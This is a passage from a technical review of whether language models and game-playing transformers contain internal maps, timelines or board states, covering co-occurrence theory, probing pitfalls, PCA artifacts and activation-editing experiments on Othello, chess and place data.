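Static embeddings learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other, so any map in them must already be present in those counts. Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 explain how. Karkada and colleagues start from the ratio r between how often two words occur together and how often they would do so by chance. They showed that training word embeddings approximately makes the product of two words' vectors equal to

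M = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

If two neighbouring states occur together five times as often as chance, M is 2 × 4/6, or 1.33. M is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as chance, and −0.67 if they occur together half as often as chance. Words that often appear together therefore get similar vectors.

A small example shows how spatial order can emerge from this. Suppose three towns are equally spaced along a road, and M falls exponentially with distance, from 1 for a town with itself to 0.37 for neighbours and 0.14 for the two end towns. The embeddings have to reproduce these numbers. After subtracting the average vector, their largest principal component gives the towns the values −0.66, 0 and 0.66, which match their order and equal spacing along the road. The second component is smaller and separates the middle town from the other two. The only input was how often the names occur together.

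To apply this to a real map, Karkada and colleagues calculated a table of M for the 48 contiguous US states from the distances between their centres, assuming exponential decay. Its main components vary slowly across the country, as do those of the real embeddings and of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The agreement is only qualitative, since they chose the rate of decay by eye. They also left out Gemma's largest component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. In the case of years, real text departs from the assumption at the two world wars, where the curve has kinks because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them.

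The theory also explains why the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between them. They model each word as having a centre in time, t, around which it is more common. The chance of seeing words i and j together is then

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on how far apart the centres are. If thousands of words follow this pattern, the main components grow in proportion to the number of words. The deletion changes at most 144 entries in a huge table and hardly affects these components. Karkada and colleagues expect the same to hold for geography, where the words with a location would include many besides place names. Barenholtz's British spellings and American universities are words of this kind.

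*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) discusses this result alongside related work by Korchinski and colleagues, who found that discrete attributes, such as gender, produce parallelograms, with the vectors for king, man, woman and queen at the corners. Continuous attributes, such as latitude, produce circles or maps. The 2026 paper extends the approach to hierarchies of categories. A place has both kinds of attribute, because it has a position and belongs to a country. Co-occurrence counts could therefore support a decoded map because they vary smoothly with distance, because they reflect country membership, or both. The theory does not establish which matters more for Llama-2's scores.

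These results weaken the contrast between surface statistics and a map of the world. If the statistics have the shape of a map, a model that compresses them well will contain a rough map, even without any further concept of places. However, Karkada and colleagues prove this only for word embeddings, which have one vector per word. In their static embeddings, "May" was out of place among the months because it is also a common verb, and they had to exclude it when calculating the components. In Gemma, when the prompt made clear that the word referred to a month, the months formed a better circle in later layers. The theory does not yet cover this use of context, which a language model also needs to work out which place a name refers to.

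## How fitting and drawing can produce a map-like shape

Gurnee and Tegmark warned that a probe might be able to produce a world map from country membership alone, because it can learn each country's position from the training labels. They expect language models to have a separate yes/no feature for each country, so it matters how much of their map such features could explain.

### A map from five yes/no features

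Suppose a model has one feature for each of Norway, Egypt, India, Japan and Brazil, and no other geographic information. The activation for any Egyptian city is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A latitude probe can learn the weights (62, 27, 20, 36, −10) and a longitude probe can learn (10, 30, 77, 138, −55), which are roughly the coordinates of the five countries' centres. The probes then place both Cairo and Aswan at 27° N, 30° E.

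| Country | Where the probe puts every place | Two cities and their true positions |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 62° N, 10° E | Oslo (59.9° N, 10.8° E), Tromsø (69.6° N, 19.0° E) |
| Egypt | 27° N, 30° E | Cairo (30.0° N, 31.2° E), Aswan (24.1° N, 32.9° E) |
| India | 20° N, 77° E | Delhi (28.6° N, 77.2° E), Chennai (13.1° N, 80.3° E) |
| Japan | 36° N, 138° E | Sapporo (43.1° N, 141.4° E), Fukuoka (33.6° N, 130.4° E) |
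| Brazil | 10° S, 55° W | Manaus (3.1° S, 60.0° W), Porto Alegre (30.0° S, 51.2° W) |

The squared errors in latitude for these ten cities add up to about 705, compared with 7,568 for guessing the mean latitude for each city. This gives an R² of 1 − 705/7,568, or 0.91. For longitude, R² is above 0.99. All ten dots land on the right continent, and none of the ten cities has to be in the training data.

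The features contain no layout. If the experimenter swapped the coordinates of Norway and Brazil in the training data, the probe would fit the false map just as well, because Norway is no closer to Egypt than to Japan in the activations.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz measured how well a place's country alone predicts its coordinates in the real data. A predictor that assigns each place the average position of the training places in its true country has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both from the probe on Llama-2-7B. Only 3 to 4 percent of the variance in coordinates lies within countries, so even a perfect map of every country's interior could add no more than 0.04 to R². For historical figures, the century of death accounts for 99.6 percent of the variance in the year of death.

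The country predictor is given each place's true country, while Llama-2 has to work it out from the name. The predictor's score still shows that R² hardly measures where places are within a country. In another test, Barenholtz replaced each of the Llama-2 probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards everything the probe decodes about positions inside a country, yet R² rose to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Most of the gain presumably came from places that the probe had put in or near the wrong country. Replacing each predicted year of death with the average prediction for the true century likewise raised R² from 0.78 to 0.94.

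### Order within countries and centuries

Barenholtz scored only the finer detail by subtracting each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating the differences. A probe that only distinguishes between groups gets a correlation of 0 because it predicts the same position for every member of a group.

| Source of the predictions | Within continents (latitude / longitude) | Within countries (latitude / longitude) | Within centuries (year of death) |
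|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| True country or century | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 | 0 |

Llama-2's order within continents is less impressive when compared with the last row, which uses only the name of the country. Its order within countries is weak, with a correlation of 0.35, which corresponds to about 12 percent of the variance.

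These figures could mean that the activations contain little information about where places lie within a country, or that this probe extracts it poorly. To find out, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from country membership to the activations, subtracted its output, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations and nearly all of the probe's success, leaving an R² of 0.01 or less. But the new probe ordered places within countries better than the original one, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude on Llama-2-7B, and 0.47 and 0.49 on Pythia-2.8B.

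An R² near zero and a correlation of 0.55 are compatible. The correlation corresponds to about 30 percent of the variance within countries. Variance within countries is only 4 percent of the total, so this comes to about 1 percent of the total. The original probe probably did worse because ridge regression chose its weights to reduce the total error, which depends almost entirely on sorting places into countries.

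The five-feature model would score zero on this test, so Llama-2 contains more geography than a list of countries. Static word embeddings can account for part of the extra information but not most of it. The dataset of United States places supports the same conclusion. A feature for the country can't help there because it is on for every name, yet the Llama-2 models have an R² of 0.80 to 0.86. However, features for states or regions could produce a map of the United States, just as features for countries can produce a world map.

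For historical figures, the correlation within centuries was only 0.13 after the same procedure. Llama-2-7B's median error on these figures is 95 years, which is too large to tell who died first within a century. The result doesn't extend to the *New York Times* headlines, which all come from 2010 to 2020, so a feature for the century can't explain any of the R² of 0.75 that Llama-2-70B reaches on them. Barenholtz did not analyse the headlines.

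### Leaving out whole regions

Most of the published scores come from random splits that put about 20 percent of the names in the test set. Places cluster, so a test place nearly always has close neighbours in the training set. If a suburb has five neighbours in the data, the chance that all five are also in the test set is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The probe can therefore do well by giving a new name roughly the position of similar training names, whether or not the model arranges regions correctly relative to one another. Gurnee and Tegmark took some precautions, such as keeping all the buildings of a complex like LaGuardia airport on the same side of the split. This prevents the most obvious leaks, but most test places still have neighbours in the training set.

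A stricter test leaves a whole region out of the probe's training data. In the five-feature model, the Egyptian feature is never active when the probe is trained without Egypt, so the probe gives it no weight and places every Egyptian city at the average of the training map. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time and measured the proximity error, which is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random guessing. The table shows the averages for Llama-2-70B.

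| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

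The error for an unseen country more than doubles but stays well below chance. For an unseen borough the error comes close to chance, while for an unseen century or year it changes little. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the unseen countries, they found that the probe usually put them in the right direction from the average of the training data but at the wrong distance. They consider this "weak evidence" that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorises how to convert that layout to degrees.

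Features for larger regions would produce the same pattern. Suppose two training countries share a regional feature, each also has a feature of its own, and both lie 30 degrees north of the map's average. To fit them, the probe's regional weight r and each country's weight k must add up to 30. With a small penalty, ridge regression gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, r² + 2k², which is r = 20 and k = 10. A third country in the region, also 30 degrees north but left out of training, has only the regional weight, so the probe places it in the right direction but only 20 degrees from the average, although the model contains no coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of features whose boundaries differ from those of countries could explain their result.

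A probe trained without Portugal has still been trained on neighbouring Spain. Barenholtz removed the neighbours too by holding out one of five continents at a time, and Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates under random splits to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Every other representation in the comparison also did worse than guessing the mean. The median longitude error for the Americas was 152 degrees, which puts them on roughly the opposite side of the world. Some structure carried over, since the median latitude error for Asia was only 6.5 degrees.

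This test is harsh because the Americas lie west of almost everything else in the data, so a probe trained without them was trained on few similar longitudes. The probe would still work if the model represented longitude along one straight axis. But if the model represented places with a mesh of reference points, the probe would fail even if the model's map were accurate, because it could not have learned weights for the American points. The result is therefore strong evidence against a single linear axis that spans the globe, but much weaker evidence against a map in some other form.

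The results for time are better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and held out each in turn. R² for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.78 to 0.19, but the errors were concentrated at the ends of the timeline, with a median of 509 years for deaths up to 1150 and 337 years for deaths from 1815 onwards. For the three middle periods, the median error was between 97 and 133 years, close to the 101 years for all figures under random splits. The probe can evidently estimate dates within a gap of about two centuries, but it can't extend the timeline beyond the dates in its training data. The results for the middle periods don't show that it can order people within a gap, because putting everybody who died between 1600 and 1814 at the midpoint would give a median error of only about 54 years.

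### Arcs, horseshoes and grids

Principal component analysis (PCA) and multidimensional scaling arrange items without being fitted to their true coordinates, but both tend to produce certain shapes whenever the similarity between items decreases smoothly with distance.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied a plot of 401 members of the US House of Representatives, based on 669 votes from 2005. They took the distance d between two members to be roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed, and converted it to a dissimilarity of 1 − e^(−d). This dissimilarity is close to d when d is small and levels off when d is large, so the plot depends mainly on comparisons between similar members. The three-dimensional plot produced by multidimensional scaling shows two horseshoes, one for each party.

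To explain the shape, the researchers worked out what the method does to people spaced evenly along a straight line. For a person at position t between 0 and 1, the two plotted coordinates are approximately

√0.07 × sin(3.67(t − ½)) and √0.02 × cos(6.39(t − ½))

Five people at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are therefore plotted at (−0.26, −0.14), (−0.21, 0), (0, 0.14), (0.21, 0) and (0.26, −0.14). These points form an arch, although the people stand on a line. Diaconis and colleagues also explain more generally that, for dissimilarities of this kind, the first coordinate always increases along the order while the second rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe.

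The order of items along a horseshoe is real, but the bend does not reveal a second property of the items. Even the order may reflect something other than the property a reader has in mind. In the House data, the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal side on 3 of 20 important votes, but never on the same one. They had identical liberal ratings, but the plot ranked them 248th and 373rd because it reflects how often members vote together, not ideology as such.

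The curves that years form in language models have the same mathematical origin. Karkada and colleagues show that plotting word embeddings for years on any two principal components gives Lissajous curves, the looping figures traced by two waves of different frequencies. A curved timeline can still contain information about dates, but its curvature isn't separate evidence of a sophisticated model of history.

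In two dimensions the shapes can be more misleading. Neighbouring populations tend to be genetically similar. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes how this similarity alone creates periodic patterns in maps of principal components, which researchers can mistake for traces of particular migrations. The paper also presents versions of principal component analysis that correct for the effect.

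An unsupervised map can also be accurate. *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography* compares the first two principal components of genetic data from 1,378 people in 37 European populations with the populations' true locations. Earlier studies had noted that such plots bear a striking resemblance to the map of Europe. The researchers aligned the genetic plot with the true locations using Procrustes analysis, which can shift, rotate and rescale a whole picture but can't move individual points. This alignment fits only a handful of numbers, while a coordinate probe on Llama-2-70B fits more than 16,000.

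Researchers have recently disagreed about how little it takes to produce a grid from a language model's activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a 4 by 4 grid and wrote out random walks between neighbouring words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words, averaged the activations for each word and plotted the first two principal components. After enough words, the plot looked like the grid. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the structure in the prompt.

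Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, produced a similar grid without a language model. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector e of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

new vector = e + average of the neighbours' e

PCA on the random vectors gave a shapeless cloud, but after this single step it gave a clear 4 by 4 grid. The new vectors for two neighbouring words in the middle of the grid each include a quarter of the other's original vector, so their cosine similarity rises from about 0 to about 0.4. The similarity between words far apart stays near 0. PCA reconstructs the whole grid from these local similarities.

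Some attention heads in Llama copy information from the previous word into the current one. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so these heads would mix neighbours together much as Arditi's formula does. When Arditi switched off the 32 heads that do this most, the grid in the plot broke up. Switching off 32 heads that find what followed a word earlier in the text left the grid intact but cut the total probability on valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.40. The model can therefore do the task poorly while the plot still shows a clear grid. Arditi's explanation is incomplete, because the copying heads work from the start of the prompt while the grid appears only after many words.

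Park and colleagues knew about the pitfalls of PCA and also measured the total squared distance between neighbouring words' activations. This distance fell as the prompt grew longer, which confirms that neighbours become more similar. Mixing would have the same effect, so the measurement can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) responded with prompts that alternate between walks on a grid and walks on a ring of the same 16 words. With equal amounts of both, they found the grid and the ring in separate, perpendicular sets of directions, and argued that copying alone would blend the two. The pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because principal components are always perpendicular and the researchers had not yet measured how well each set of directions matches its graph. In their ring experiment, the normalised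 distance between neighbours rose from 0.785 for short prompts to 0.828 for long ones, although it should fall if the ring is emerging.

Their interventions are more convincing. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring prompt moved the model's preferences 45 percent of the way towards the grid, while adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of graph, but it doesn't show that the model contains the layout in the plot.

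Projection may produce artifacts in the word grids, the circles of months and curves of years, the maps made from word counts by multidimensional scaling, and the plot of Othello probe weights. For these pictures, it is useful to check whether the researchers ran the same method on artificial data with only local similarity, as Arditi did. The decoded Othello boards and the Llama-2 map and timelines don't have this problem, because their layout comes from the experimenter's grid or from regression on true coordinates and dates.

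### Choices in the drawing

On a board that shows only the most probable label for each square, a square where the probe gives black 34 percent and the other two labels 33 percent each looks the same as one where it gives black 99 percent. Readers can check whether the figure shades squares by confidence, as some of the Othello boards do, or whether the text reports how often the probe is right when it is unsure.

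A single board is also a poor guide to accuracy. If a probe gets 95 percent of squares right and its errors are independent, about 1 board in 27 has no errors (0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.038). At 98 percent, more than a quarter of boards are perfect. Because even a mediocre probe produces some flawless boards, readers also need to know the average number of wrong squares per board and how the example was chosen.

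In Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world, the colour of each dot shows the place's true continent. Their map of the United States colours each dot by its true state and adds a larger dot at the median prediction for each state. Colouring by the true labels makes overlapping clouds of dots easier to tell apart. The larger dots hide the scatter of the individual predictions. If the errors for 100 places in a state are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, their median will typically be off by only about 0.6 degrees. A reader can check how much of the map is in the predicted positions alone by viewing it in greyscale, ignoring the larger dots and trying to find the borders between continents or states.

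Lines between true neighbours also suggest an order that the dots alone may lack, though they make it easier to compare a plot with the true graph. Arditi drew dashed lines between neighbouring words on the plots of the 4 by 4 grid, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues drew the same dots twice, once with blue lines for the grid and once with red lines for the ring. A reader can ignore the lines and count how many words have a true neighbour as their closest dot. A word on the grid has on average three neighbours among the 15 other words, so random placement would give about 20 percent.

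The choice of layer can change a picture completely. In the ring experiment by Park and colleagues, "apple" and "orange" are close together at layer 6 and on opposite sides of the ring by about layer 26. So can the choice of components. When the researchers put the days of the week in a scrambled order on a ring, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The layer matters less for the Llama-2 map, because the scores level off after about half of the layers. The best safeguard is to choose the layer without the test data. Barenholtz used a held-out fifth of the training names to pick a layer, then scored that layer once on the test names. If a paper shows only one layer, readers can look for a plot of the scores at every layer to see whether that layer is typical or an isolated peak.

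## Editing the decoded board or map and watching the output

A probe can accurately decode a board that the network does not use. Suppose a network holds two copies of the board and only one of them influences its next move. A probe trained on the other copy would be just as accurate. Editing the activations can distinguish the two copies, because only a change to the copy in use should alter the network's moves.

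Othello suits this test because its rules determine the legal moves on any board, including one that exists only inside the network. After the opening move C5, white can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter changes D5 from black to white in the network's internal board and leaves the move list alone. No legal game reaches this edited board, because black's first move always flips a disc. If the network relies on its internal board, it should stop predicting C6, which needs a black disc on D5, and start predicting B5, D3 and F5, where white could now trap a black disc against D5.

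### Changing one square

Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT with the help of their nonlinear probes. They picked one square and a new label for it, which defines a target board B′, and then adjusted the activation x at the last move in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from the target board, and α sets the size of each step. Probe training also uses L, but to adjust the probe's weights for fixed activations. An edit changes the activation, with the weights fixed, until the probe's output matches the new label.

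A single edit tends not to last. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but a probe on the sixth layer decoded the old colour again. The sixth layer can draw on the activations at earlier moves, which still match the original board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit after each subsequent layer, including the last. In the C4 example, this stopped the later layers from restoring the old colour.

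Editing worked best when it started at layer 4 and continued through the later layers. The researchers explain that the earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, but too few layers remained for the network to work out new moves from it.

They tested the method on 1,000 positions whose target boards can arise in legal play and 1,000 whose target boards cannot. If the target board allows N moves, the error is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most probable ones, plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Without an edit, the average error was 2.68 for reachable boards and 2.59 for unreachable ones. With the edit, it fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so a case with any error has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least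 94 percent of the reachable cases had no errors.

The unreachable boards are a demanding test because the network can't have learned a list of moves for positions that never occur. The results are also hard to explain as an artifact of searching for an activation that produces the desired moves, because the method doesn't use those moves. It changes the activation only until the probe decodes the square differently, and the network's own later layers then produce the new moves.

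An activation represents all 64 squares at once, so editing one square might disturb the others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the probe's output on the other squares, but this didn't clearly help. The average error in this comparison was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's size.

### Adding a fixed vector

Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with one addition at each layer:

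x′ = x + αv

where v is the linear probe's direction for the new label (mine, yours or empty) on the chosen square. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the direction for "mine" is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (−3, 1). Its position along the direction is −1.8 + 0.8, or −1. Adding three times the direction gives (−1.2, 3.4), whose position along it is 2, so the activation now lies on the "mine" side.

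| Edit | Average error, no edit | Steps with the nonlinear probe | Adding one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Editing with a fixed vector works at least as well as taking gradient steps and is easier to interpret. Gradient steps can find a different change for every position, while the vector for a given square and label is the same in every game. Its success indicates that the direction represents much the same thing across positions. The edits also have the effects that the mine/yours labels predict, which supports those labels.

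As with the earlier method, the edit works only if the vectors are added at enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still read the original board from what earlier layers added to the residual stream, or that the network may repair its own computation after an edit. Edits also worked on positions after move 30, where they reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore still uses the board late in the game, although probes decode it less accurately then.

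The researchers also edited the record of which discs the latest move had flipped. They subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for one such disc and checked whether the network predicted moves as if that disc had not flipped. The error fell substantially, from 1.69 to 0.49, but the effect was less complete than when they edited the board directly.

In later experiments, Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once by adding the vectors for all of them, and the errors stayed close to zero. Probes built from separate square and label vectors also worked. For each test position, however, they tried every combination of ten strengths for the vectors, so the result shows that a suitable combined edit exists, but not that a single fixed strength would work everywhere.

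Chawla and colleagues tested whether a network trained on two games uses the same board representation for both. They edited positions from one game using vectors from the other game's probe. These edits worked nearly as well as those from the matching probe, even for classic Othello and DelFlank, whose probe directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. The two games therefore seem to share much of the representation that influences moves. Chawla and colleagues caution that they edited all eight layers at once and had not fully tuned the strength of the edits, which may have hidden differences between the probes.

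*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) makes a larger edit, using linear probes to replace the whole state of a cube puzzle inside a network with another state equally far from the solution. The researchers chose pairs of states with no good next move in common. They treat how often the network outputs a good move for the new state as a measure of how strongly its predictions depend on its internal state.

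### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used their edits to draw a different kind of picture. A latent saliency map shows how much each square of the internal board contributes to one predicted move. The procedure is:

1. Record the probability p₀ that the network gives to the move.
2. Change one square in the internal board, run the remaining layers, and record the move's new probability pₛ.
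3. Give that square the score p₀ − pₛ.
4. Repeat this from the original activations for every other square.
5. Subtract the average score for the board and colour the squares, with red for high scores and blue for low ones.

After the opening C5, white has three legal moves, including C6. Suppose the network divides its probability evenly among the legal moves, giving each 0.33. If D5 turns white, C6 becomes illegal and its probability drops to about 0, so D5 scores 0.33. E4 also scores highly, because white needs its disc there to trap the one on D5. If D4 turns white instead, C6 stays legal, but white now has five legal moves, so the probability of C6 falls to 0.20. D4 therefore scores 0.13, although it doesn't affect whether C6 is legal. A moderately warm colour may therefore reflect competition from other moves.

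For the network trained on random games, the maps for its top predictions highlight exactly the squares that make each move legal, and other squares nearly always score lower. For the network trained on championship games, these squares usually score highly too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues infer that the first network learned the rules, while the second learned to choose good moves, which depend on the whole board. They suggest that an experienced Othello player could guess the first network's goal from its maps.

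Strategy is a plausible explanation for the extra coloured squares, but imprecise edits could also cause some or all of them. The championship network has a less accurate internal board. Even the best nonlinear probes mislabel about six of its squares, so an edit aimed at one square may disturb others and spread the scores across the map. Karvonen says that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their methods on a network trained on human games.

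The maps also miss squares that matter only in combination. If a move traps two discs in a row, the move stays legal when only the farther disc changes colour, so only the nearer one stands out. If a move traps discs in two directions, breaking either line leaves the move legal, and neither line may stand out. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Changing pairs of squares would reveal some of these combinations, but a board has 2,016 pairs to test.

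Hazineh and colleagues drew similar maps for their own network and included moves that were illegal on the actual board. A move's score rose when a change would make it legal and fell when a change would make it illegal. A general loss of accuracy could not explain effects in both directions.

### Removing chess pieces

Karvonen ran a similar test on networks trained on human chess games. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. The text of the game stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal with the piece removed.

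| Network | Legal on edited board, no edit | Legal on edited board, with edit | Legal on original board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

A vector could achieve much of the rise from about 41 to about 91 percent just by discouraging moves from one square, since most other moves would be legal with or without the piece. The last column helps to distinguish this effect from a real change in the network's board. For the 16-layer network, 92.0 percent of the moves were legal on the edited board and 85.4 percent on the original one, so at least 6.6 percent were legal only with the piece gone. These include moves onto the square the piece had occupied, which suggests that the network treated the square as empty.

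The edits had side effects. After Karvonen removed a pawn from c2, the probe's heat map showed the other pawns less distinctly. When Karvonen edited only one layer of the 8-layer network, the share of legal moves rose from 7.7 percent at the first layer to 85.5 percent at the fifth, then fell to 42.5 percent at the last. With no edit, 41 percent of moves are legal, so editing the last layer did almost nothing and editing the first did serious damage. When Karvonen chose a separate edit strength for each position by looking for legal moves, the share reached about 98 percent, which is an estimate of the best possible result rather than a fair test of the method.

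Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of the players' skill. He used a vector equal to the average activation in games between strong players minus the average in games between weak ones. Adding this vector raised the 16-layer network's win rate against Stockfish's weakest level from 16.7 to 43.2 percent in games that started with 20 random moves. Subtracting it in ordinary games cut the win rate from 69.6 to 11.9 percent. The improvement is more informative, because almost any disturbance could make a network play worse.

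*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) repeated the removal test on a 12-layer network with nearly 500,000 edits. With no edit, the network gave an average total probability of 0.41 to continuations legal on the edited board. Subtracting the linear probe's vector raised this to 0.888.

The control experiments make it unlikely that any large enough disturbance would have the same effect. Random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent for the probe vectors. Adding the network's actual activation from six tokens later in the same game, roughly three single moves, disrupted it more than a vector aimed at one piece did. The network then gave only 0.62 of its probability to continuations legal on the later board and 0.55 to those legal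 on the original board.

Davis and colleagues also give an example that a simple ban on moving one piece cannot explain. After white moves a pawn from e2 to e4 and black replies with a pawn from d7 to d5, their network gives 75.8 percent of its probability to white's e4 pawn capturing on d5. They edited four squares so that black's d5 pawn was back on d7 and the e7 pawn was on e5. This leaves the e4 pawn with no legal move, although the label of e4 is unchanged. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76 percent to moving the d2 pawn. It evidently used the new positions of black's pawns to determine what white's pawn could do. This single example shows that such edits can work but doesn't show how often they do.

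In the same study, Davis and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and derived edit vectors from their features in two ways. Both kinds of vector did only slightly better than no edit. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder learns whatever features help it rebuild activations, and that these need not correspond to particular pieces on particular squares.

Even good vectors work only at a suitable strength. Davis and colleagues scaled theirs to half the length of the normalised activation, because much weaker edits had little effect and much stronger ones produced nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) had earlier studied chess networks in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, and found that the strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer to keep the outputs valid.

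### Editing places and dates in language models

There is much less evidence that language models use the decoded maps and timelines. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of a time neuron in Llama-2-7B, the model changed the decade it gave for a song, film or book. This effect is specific enough to fit their account of what the neuron does.

This test covers one neuron and one kind of answer. The result could look much the same if the neuron only made the digits of some decades more likely. If the model uses a timeline more widely, the timeline should also affect its answers about who was alive when the song came out, or which of two films came first. Gurnee and Tegmark also switched off individual space and time neurons and checked which predictions got worse. This can show that a prediction depends on a neuron, but not that the neuron acts as a coordinate.

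In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) looked for causal effects of spatial representations in two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. Editing these representations affected how well the models predicted words and performed a task that requires geographic information. This is evidence that the models use something the spatial probes found. However, a change in performance is less specific than the Othello result, where editing one square produces a new set of moves that the experimenter can list in advance.

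An equally strict test of a map would move a city to a chosen location and check several consequences at once, such as the nearest large cities, the direction to the coast and the length of a flight to London. Such a test is harder to design than one for a board game. A model may also have memorised that Paris is in France separately from any map, and editing the coordinates would not change that fact. Some answers would then match the new location and others the old one, even if the model normally uses its map for distances.

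### Accurate probes that give no control

Hazineh and colleagues tested each layer of their eight-layer Othello network separately. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the network on one move, and edited its activation at a single layer to represent the board after the other. They then compared the output scores with those the other move really produces. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. The edits had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes decoded the board there with about 99.5 percent accuracy.

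The network may still use its board to choose moves, but finish doing so before the last layers. The board may then remain in the residual stream only because nothing erased it. Hazineh and colleagues similarly conclude that the board is complete by the middle layers and that the network uses the information from those layers. Karvonen's results for single layers follow the same pattern. The most accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the best one for an edit.

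The failed edits in one-layer networks are harder to interpret. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that such shallow networks do not use the board to choose moves, but if the edit comes after a network's only layer, it can affect only the final linear step. The failure would then show that this step does not use the board, though the layer itself still might. Edits did change the output of a network with four layers and one attention head, much as they did in the eight-layer network.

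*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attempts to make networks predict illegal moves. Choosing inputs that mislead a board probe was not an effective way to mislead the network, and training the network and probe together barely improved the legality of its moves. The researchers infer a weak causal link between the decoded board and the predictions. In their networks, however, the probe and the final prediction step both read the same activation. An accurate board at that point could be left over from earlier computation, so the result does not contradict successful edits in middle layers. It still shows that improving a decoded board does not necessarily improve play.

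### How the environment affects editing

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) asked when a decodable state is also editable. They trained the same eight-layer transformer on several environments and used the same methods on each, so differences in the results would mainly reflect the environment.

Four of the environments are versions of Othello. The first has the standard rules. In the second, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own, and trapped discs still flip. The third has this looser placement rule but no flips. The fourth has the standard placement rule but no flips, and its games always fill the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour.

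The researchers also built Rayworld, in which two discs move in straight lines across a flat area. An observer sends out a fan of rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or zero if it hits nothing. The network receives one row of brightness values per time step and predicts the next row. An edit moves one disc to a new place.

They compared three methods. The linear edit makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's output towards the target. The gradient edit takes repeated steps using a nonlinear probe, as Li and colleagues did. The inverse map is a separate small network trained to predict an activation from the state of the board or discs. Its output replaces the original activation at one layer.

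To score an edit, Brodjian and colleagues looked at the part of the output that should change. If d₁ is the distance from the edited prediction to the correct output for the edited world, and d₀ is the distance to the correct output for the original world, then

Edit Index = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

The index is +1 for a perfect edit and −1 if the prediction still matches the original world exactly. If d₀ is 0.4 and d₁ is 0.1, the index is 0.3/0.5, or +0.6. The researchers count an edit as successful if the index is at least +0.4 and the error over the whole output falls by at least a quarter. The probe scores in the table run from 0 for a decoder that doesn't use the network to 1 for a perfect one.

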